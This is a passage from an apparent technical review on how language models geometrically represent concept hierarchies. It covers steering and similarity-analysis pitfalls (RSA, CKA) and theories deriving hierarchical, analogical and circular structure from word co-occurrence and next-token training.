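Kozlowski and Boutyline then pushed a word's hidden state along one axis and asked the model to rate the word on another. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to rate it as soft. This side effect was larger for pairs of axes with a higher cosine between them, although it was much smaller in the 70B model, where the intended changes were also harder to produce. So the angles between axes are related to the model's behaviour, which correlations alone couldn't show.

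This is a problem for the strict idea of a linear representation. Things can be both beautiful and hard, so a direction for beauty shouldn't change softness. A different inner product might make the two axes orthogonal, but adding this particular vector would still change softness. The researchers also chose the layers where preliminary tests had shown the clearest structure, so the correlations may be lower in other layers.

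### Agreement between models

RSA can also measure how similar models' representations are to each other. Xu and colleagues compared 67 models this way and found that those more similar to LLaMA3-70B also did better on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83. This doesn't show that the similarity causes the better performance, since larger models with more training data tend to have both.

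*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) studied 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' tables of dot products between centred vectors. A score of 1 means the tables are identical except for scale. At matching relative depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7 through most of the network.

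*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the usual version of CKA can be high even for unrelated vectors when there are few words and many coordinates. For n words with random vectors of d coordinates, it is roughly d / (n + d), which is 0.98 for 100 words and 4,096 coordinates. This happens because the vectors are all nearly orthogonal, so both tables have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Hu and colleagues used a version that leaves out the diagonal, and compared their scores with those from 200 random reassignments of the words.

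Similar inputs can also make networks look alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) shows this with untrained image networks, which give similar vectors to similar images whatever the images show. In language models, names that share a token, such as "dog" and "hunting dog", could have the same effect. Hu and colleagues partly addressed this by randomly reassigning words among their prompts, which lowered the agreement between models. The models also agreed less with Word2Vec and GloVe than with each other, so these word vectors don't account for everything the models share.

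They also measured how context shifts a concept. For each of about 1,000 words, they subtracted its hidden state in a neutral prompt from the one in a prompt about a particular aspect of the word, such as its sensory properties. The shifts went in many directions, none of which explained more than 15% of the variance. Concrete words varied less in direction than abstract ones, though the correlations were modest (between −0.21 and −0.41).

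To test whether models share these shifts, the researchers predicted them from one model to another. Suppose that in model A, the shift of "owl" has a cosine of 0.8 with the shift of "canary" and 0.2 with that of "oak". If "canary" shifts by (1, 0) in model B and "oak" by (0, 1), the prediction for "owl" in model B is

0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

For words left out of the averaging, such predictions matched the real shifts clearly better than predictions made with shuffled weights or random vectors, which both scored near zero. But these baselines discard all information about which words are alike. Using weights from Word2Vec would show whether the prediction depends on the shifts in model A or only on ordinary word similarity.

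The models aren't fully independent either. Mistral AI made its three Ministral models by shrinking a larger Mistral model, and different companies train their models on overlapping text.

Searching for the best-matching layers can inflate similarity scores. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of so many scores will exceed a typical one by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data. When they compared language models with image models this way, the apparent tendency for overall similarity structure to converge with scale largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained. For a hierarchy, this could mean that two models both place owls near canaries but differ in whether they place birds closer to fish or to trees.

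### Strong features can hide weak ones

Similarity scores give more weight to features that change the vectors a lot, which aren't always the most important ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. Yet in the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to the follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

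Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can rank the similarity of networks in the wrong order. Two networks trained only on hard features looked less similar to each other than to a network trained only on easy ones. Cosine distances and ordinary distances gave similar results. The hard feature still mattered, because moving the vectors along its direction changed the network's answer about that feature.

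Part of the explanation is that networks learn easy features first, and common features take up more variance than rare ones. There are also more ways to represent a hard feature than an easy one. Suppose two networks recognise animals that fly or swim, but not both. Network A has one coordinate for "flies but doesn't swim" and one for "swims but doesn't fly", and adds them. Network B has one for "does at least one" and one for "does both", and subtracts the second from the first.

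| Animal | Network A | Network B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| owl | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | yes |
| trout | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | yes |
| duck | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | no |

The networks always give the same answer, but the rank correlation between their distances is −1. In network A, the wolf and the duck are the closest pair, and the owl and the trout are the furthest apart. In network B, it is the other way round. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes a similar case. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that similarities can even drift during training, as a network moves between arrangements that work equally well. A low RSA score is therefore weak evidence that two models use different concepts.

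In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues still consider these comparisons useful. When networks look alike because they share an easy feature, the similarity is real, and the agreement often seen between separately trained systems may reflect constraints on learning. They doubt that a better measure alone would solve the problem. Whitening, which gives every direction equal weight, would make weak features count for more but also amplify noise. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually find the features to test with the same biased methods.

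### Similarity without a shared hierarchy

High agreement can be misleading too. The running example has eight words: two flowers, two trees, two birds and two fish. In the concept tree, words in the same group are two links apart, words in neighbouring groups are four apart, and a plant and an animal are six apart. A model with only two vectors, one for all plants and one for all animals, would produce distances that have a rank correlation of 0.97 with those in the tree, even though it would give "owl" and "trout" the same vector.

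Cox, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space*, found the same problem in simulated brain data. They used lists of features to calculate the similarities between 100 things, half of them animate. A single component, mostly the difference between animate and inanimate things, accounted for 81% of the variation. A simulated brain region that recorded only whether something was animate matched the full table of similarities even with a lot of noise. It often matched the table at least as well as a region that recorded all three main components, because noise affected the more detailed code more.

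One remedy is to score each level separately. Among the four animal words alone, the two-vector model gives every pair the same distance, so its failure is obvious. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) takes this approach with image models, using odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. Some questions involve broadly different categories, some involve differences within a category, and some test the boundary between categories, with a separate noise ceiling for each type. Cox and colleagues instead predict an item's position on each component from the brain activity it evokes, then test the predictions on new items to show which components are present.

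Distances and cosines are the same in both directions, so they can't show which of two concepts is more general. Researchers need a test that depends on direction, such as checking whether the model extends a new property from birds to owls more readily than from owls to birds.

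## How word statistics and next-token training can produce the structure

If a test for a hierarchy passes its controls, the hierarchy is present in the model's vectors. It may be there because the model reasons with it, or as a side effect of learning which words appear together, since "owl" and "trout" occur in similar texts whether or not the writer has taxonomy in mind. Several theories derive this kind of geometry from training. Each makes strong assumptions and explains a different part of the geometry.

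### Why gradient descent favours parallel directions

The next-token objective does not determine the angles between vectors, but the training algorithm may still make some arrangements more likely than others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a simplified language, where the text and the next token both depend on hidden yes/no concepts. Each text fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not sex, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". Every combination of concept values has its own token.

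In this language, concepts can become directions simply because the model learns the right odds. Suppose that female words are twice as likely as their male counterparts in every text that leaves sex open. For the context vector λ of any such text, an accurate model satisfies

λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = ln 2

λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man)) = ln 2

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the two steps differ only in directions orthogonal to all these context vectors, so their components in the space spanned by the context vectors are identical. The argument works if the concepts are independent, but in real text the odds between "man" and "woman" shift with the topic.

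Jiang and colleagues' main result doesn't need constant odds. Some texts fix the concept and make one of the two words impossible. Softmax can't produce a probability of exactly 0, so training keeps pushing the words' scores apart. Let w₁ be the context vector when the text fixes "female", and w₀ when it fixes "male". For each pair of words, gradient descent changes the difference v between their unembedding vectors to reduce

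exp(−w₁·v) + exp(w₀·v)

The same two context vectors push on every pair, so all the differences turn towards the same direction.

For example, let w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (−1, 0), and let the differences for two pairs start at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training increases the first coordinate of both and leaves the second unchanged. When the first coordinates reach 3, the cosine between the differences has risen from −1 to 0.8, and at 10 it is 0.98. But the updates shrink as the loss falls. Reaching 3 takes about 10 units of training time (the learning rate times the number of steps), and reaching 10 takes about 11,000. The theorem describes the limit of endless training, which a real model may not approach.

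In simulations with three to seven concepts, difference vectors for the same concept had average cosines of at least 0.97. Difference vectors for separate concepts were nearly orthogonal, even when the concepts depended on each other. Jiang and colleagues also took sentences in two languages from books and subtracted LLaMA-2's context vectors for one language from those for the other. They then compared the result with directions among the unembedding vectors. The French–Spanish difference matched related language directions best, although the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

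The theorem about gradient descent covers only part of next-token training, because it treats the vectors as entries in a lookup table instead of the output of a network and holds the context vectors fixed. A further theorem lets both sets of vectors change, but assumes that they start out orthogonal and equally long. The theory also assumes a token for every combination of concepts, which doesn't suit hierarchies because one combination would be a bird that isn't an animal. Simulations with some combinations missing still produced linear directions. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a direction for "animal", but not to expect the vector for "bird" to build on it.

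### Which words can follow which texts

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) starts from a table recording whether each word ever follows each context in the training data. The paper assumes that context vectors can take any value and have at least as many coordinates as there are tokens, and that training continues until the loss reaches its minimum. As a stand-in for gradient descent, it adds a penalty on the size of the vectors and shrinks that penalty to zero, acknowledging that this substitution is a heuristic in this setting.

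Under these assumptions, the scores split into two parts. One stays finite and sets the odds between words that follow a text. The other separates those words from words that never follow it, and grows without limit. The growing part depends only on the yes/no table and eventually determines the vectors' directions. If two texts allow the same next words, their context vectors end up pointing the same way, even if "owl" is more likely after one text and "trout" is more likely after the other.

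A small table shows how this could produce a hierarchy. Each text has the form "The organism that … is the".

| Text | owl | trout | rose | oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eats food | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| makes its own food | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| has feathers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| has fins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has thorns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| drops acorns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can measure how strongly the table supports a contrast between plants and animals by giving "owl" and "trout" the value 1 and "rose" and "oak" the value −1. For each text, we add up the values of the words that can follow it. We then give each word the sum of these totals over the texts it can follow. "Eats food" contributes 2 and "has feathers" contributes 1, so "owl" gets 3. "Trout" also gets 3, and the two plants get −3, so the calculation has multiplied the contrast by 3. A contrast that the calculation simply multiplies by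 a number is an eigenvector, and that number is its eigenvalue. The contrast between "owl" and "trout" has an eigenvalue of only 1, because "eats food" now contributes 1 − 1 = 0 while "has feathers" still contributes 1. The broader contrast has more support because the texts that animals share count towards it.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analyse a larger table of this kind. Its strongest direction separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. Combining directions gives narrower concepts: a word's sign on one direction picks out animals, its signs on two pick out mammals, and its signs on three pick out felines. They also show that, with a simpler squared loss, the model learns stronger directions faster, so it would learn to tell plants from animals before owls from trout.

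The predictions matched a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct texts. Large language models are far from these conditions. Gemma-2B's representations have far fewer coordinates than its vocabulary has tokens. Most long passages also occur only once in the training data, so a model would have to memorise how each of them continues to reach the lowest possible loss.

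### Deriving the tree from pairs of words

Nava and Wyart address hierarchies directly. They start from how often two words appear near each other. Let P(i, j) be the probability of drawing the words i and j from nearby positions in a text, and let P(i) and P(j) be the words' overall frequencies. Their measure of association is

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

The measure of co-occurrence between two words is 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they appear together three times as often as that, and never more than 2. Earlier work showed that Word2Vec learns vectors whose dot products approximately equal these values.

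The central assumption is that the association between two words depends only on the number of links between them in WordNet and falls as that number grows. On Wikipedia, the average association fits the curve 1.967·e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of links. The last column converts each value back into a multiple of the chance rate.

| Links | Association | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
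| 0 (the same word) | 1.967 | 120 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 1.01 |

Take the top seven concepts of the running example: organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish. To test the plant–animal contrast, give "animal" the value 1, "bird" and "fish" 0.87, the plant concepts the matching negative values and "organism" 0. Then multiply these values by the associations with "animal" and add them up:

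- "Animal" itself contributes 1.967.
- "Bird" and "fish" contribute 2 × 0.572 × 0.87 = 1.00.
- "Plant" contributes −0.166.
- "Flower" and "tree" contribute −2 × 0.048 × 0.87 = −0.08.

The total for "animal" is about 2.71, which is 2.71 times its starting value. The same calculation for "bird" gives 2.36, also 2.71 times its starting value. So this contrast is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 2.71.

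For the contrast between birds and fish, give "bird" the value 1, "fish" −1 and everything else 0. The total for "bird" is 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80. Every other concept is equally far from both, so its total is 0. The full set of eigenvalues is:

| Eigenvalue | Direction |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | all seven concepts have the same sign |
| 2.71 | plants against animals |
| 1.80 | birds against fish |
| 1.80 | flowers against trees |
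| 1.73 and 1.06 | general concepts against specific ones |
| 1.20 | plants against animals, with the signs reversed between levels |

Word vectors vary most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. After the direction that all seven concepts share, the main axes therefore divide the tree into broad categories first and then narrower ones. The associations between related words are enough to produce these axes without labels such as "animal".

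Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for binary trees of any depth if every branch has the same shape and the association is positive and falls with distance in the tree. The proof uses the tree's symmetry: swapping "bird" and "fish" leaves every distance unchanged, so the contrast between them can't mix with directions along which they have the same value. The result extends to trees where every concept has the same number of children, even if that number is more than two. It isn't exact for irregular trees, and most of WordNet's trees are irregular.

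Noise affects the finer splits more than the broad one. The eigenvalue for the split between plants and animals is at least 0.76 from its nearest neighbour, so moderate noise hardly changes that direction. The eigenvalues for the finer splits, between birds and fish and between flowers and trees, are equal and only 0.07 above the next one. A little noise can therefore mix these two directions with each other or with the contrast between general and specific concepts. As a result, a model's third axis may have no clear meaning even when the theory is nearly right.

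### Tests on Wikipedia and Gemma

For their tests, Nava and Wyart kept 11,735 nouns that each matched a single Gemma token and had one clearly preferred sense among the candidates. They gave every noun a single parent and removed concepts that had no suitable word. The average association also fell with distance in this reduced hierarchy, and still fell when they compared only pairs whose lowest shared ancestor was at the same depth. These are averages, so individual pairs can deviate from this trend.

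They then sampled up to 5,000 binary trees of 15 concepts under each suitable root and measured the overlap between the top k directions that the theory predicts and the top k in the real vectors. The overlap is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and about k/15 if they are unrelated. Noise can blend individual directions together, and comparing whole sets avoids this problem.

The overlap was well above the shuffled control, both for word vectors derived from Wikipedia and for Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors. It also exceeded a stricter control that kept the same 15 vectors in each tree but shuffled their positions. A different decay curve gave similar results. Only 21 roots had enough descendants for 15-concept trees, but 144 had enough for seven-concept trees, and the overlap exceeded the stricter control for most of those.

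The Wikipedia vectors are labelled word2vec, but they are computed directly from the leading eigenvectors of the association table, without training a network. Their success therefore shows mainly that the associations resemble the assumed curve. The Gemma result is good evidence of a coarse-to-fine tree in the unembedding vectors but weaker evidence of how the tree arose. The prediction uses WordNet distances, so any process that gives related concepts similar vectors would score well. Comparing Gemma with the measured association of each pair would be more informative, including pairs whose association in text doesn't match their WordNet distance. For example, bees and flowers often appear together but are far apart in WordNet.

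Nava and Wyart repeated the right-angle test of Park and colleagues on vectors built only from the fitted curve and WordNet distances. These vectors reproduced the near-right angles and the high projections of held-out words, and random parents again failed the test. The results were more scattered than Gemma's, and the angles weren't exactly 90° even without noise. In the theory of Park and colleagues, the right angle follows from a requirement on steering. Nava and Wyart didn't impose that requirement, so the right angle isn't evidence that a model satisfies it. However, their vectors contain WordNet's hierarchy by construction, because they were built from its distances. The same test is still needed on vectors from the Wikipedia counts themselves.

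### Analogies and circles

Similar arguments explain other shapes. In Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, each word has a list of yes/no attributes that affect co-occurrence independently. The logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio is then a sum with one term per attribute. Take two attributes, royalty (r) and sex (s), each equal to 1 or −1. In the simplest case, the logarithm for two words is

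a·r₁r₂ + b·s₁s₂

where a and b are the strengths of the attributes. This is the dot product of vectors of the form (√a·r, √b·s). "King" is (√a, −√b), "man" is (−√a, −√b) and "woman" is (−√a, √b), so king − man + woman = (√a, √b), which is "queen". The theory predicts that analogies work better with logarithms than with the raw ratios, and Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this on Wikipedia.

Months form a circle for a related reason. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that the association between two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If it depends only on that, the leading eigenvectors are a sine and a cosine, which together trace a circle. Years, which don't wrap around, form an open curve, and places form something like a map. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine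 Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those of musical chords. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026), small networks trained only to compress lists of the words in internet texts also developed circles and clusters of related words.

The months also show why these theories are hard to test by deleting text. Karkada and colleagues removed every association between months from the Wikipedia table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May, which has other meanings). Other words supplied the missing information, since "ski" appears more with "December" and "beach" more with "August". They could still recover the circle using only the months and a few strongly seasonal words, but number words did not help. If hierarchies are equally redundant, removing every sentence that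 contains both "owl" and "bird" would change little, even if the geometry comes entirely from text statistics.

### Design or by-product

Park and colleagues derive the geometry from what a concept vector should do. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

The two positions overlap more than this suggests. The steering requirement is partly a claim that texts can suggest animals more or less strongly without changing the odds between "owl" and "trout". Where that is true, a model needs suitable vectors just to predict well, as in Jiang and colleagues' argument from constant odds. Structure that arises as a by-product can also be useful, because the later layers train on the same vectors and can use any structure they contain. Karkada and colleagues hold both that text statistics produce the geometry and that it matters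 because models compute with it.

But whether a model computes with a particular shape has to be tested case by case. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, even though it arranges the months in a circle and could in principle move halfway round. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the hidden state from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases (counting answers that were exactly 100 too high), and never a month. Some of these sums came from questions the model answered incorrectly. For "twenty months after October", it could have the correct sum, 30, and still fail to convert it to a month.

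Just 28 neurons in one layer do most of the adding. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than the 12-month circle that the statistics of month names explain. The month circle appears at the position of the answer only in later layers. It may help convert the sum to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse.

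Results for numbers are also mixed. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a model that tracks the number of characters in a line and computes with the curve that represents this count. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Qwen also represents numbers on a curve, but compares them along a single straight direction. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found the same periodic patterns in the number vectors of transformers, other language models and classical word vectors, although probes could read more from some than from others. So finding the same pattern in two models doesn't guarantee that the same information can be read from both, or that either model uses it.

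For hierarchies, Sakata and colleagues show that changing the direction for a parent concept can change a model's answers. However, those directions come from relation maps applied to hidden states, while the best evidence for Nava and Wyart's theory comes from unembedding vectors. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the overlap with the theory's prediction was much weaker, though still above the controls. Nobody has shown that word statistics explain the directions that change the answers.

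Word statistics may not be the whole explanation. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that models arranged memorised facts geometrically even when the facts contained no statistical redundancy. The models could have stored each fact as a separate association just as compactly, and known training pressures don't easily explain why they used a geometric arrangement instead.

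### Evidence that could separate the two views

Artificial languages would allow the cleanest test. Researchers could make words appear near each other according to one tree and base statements about inherited properties, such as "blips are bleggs, so blips are daxable", on another. If the geometry is a by-product of word statistics, the main axes should follow the first tree. If reasoning about inheritance shapes the geometry, the axes should move towards the second tree as the model learns to answer questions about it. The statements would themselves put words near each other, so researchers would have to adjust the rest of the text so that each pair still appeared together as often as the first tree specified.

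In existing models, researchers could split the geometry into the part predicted by measured co-occurrence and the remainder, then edit each separately. If editing the predicted part changes which properties the model extends from birds to owls, the model is using a by-product of co-occurrence. If only editing the remainder has this effect, the main axes would be present but unused, like the circle of months in the addition step. Researchers could also compare saved copies of a model from different stages of training. If a plant–animal axis appears long before the model can answer questions about inheritance, and doesn't change when the model learns to answer them, it would be hard to argue that the axis developed for that purpose.

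Ambiguous words are another good test case, because Nava and Wyart's theory covers only unambiguous single words in small, regular trees. A table of word pairs has a single row for both senses of "plant", while hidden states can separate them. Karkada and colleagues saw a similar effect with "May". When the prompt made clear that it was a month, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. *Context Is King* (2026) gives models an order for familiar concepts that conflicts with the learned one. The geometry follows the order in the prompt, which no fixed table of word pairs contains.
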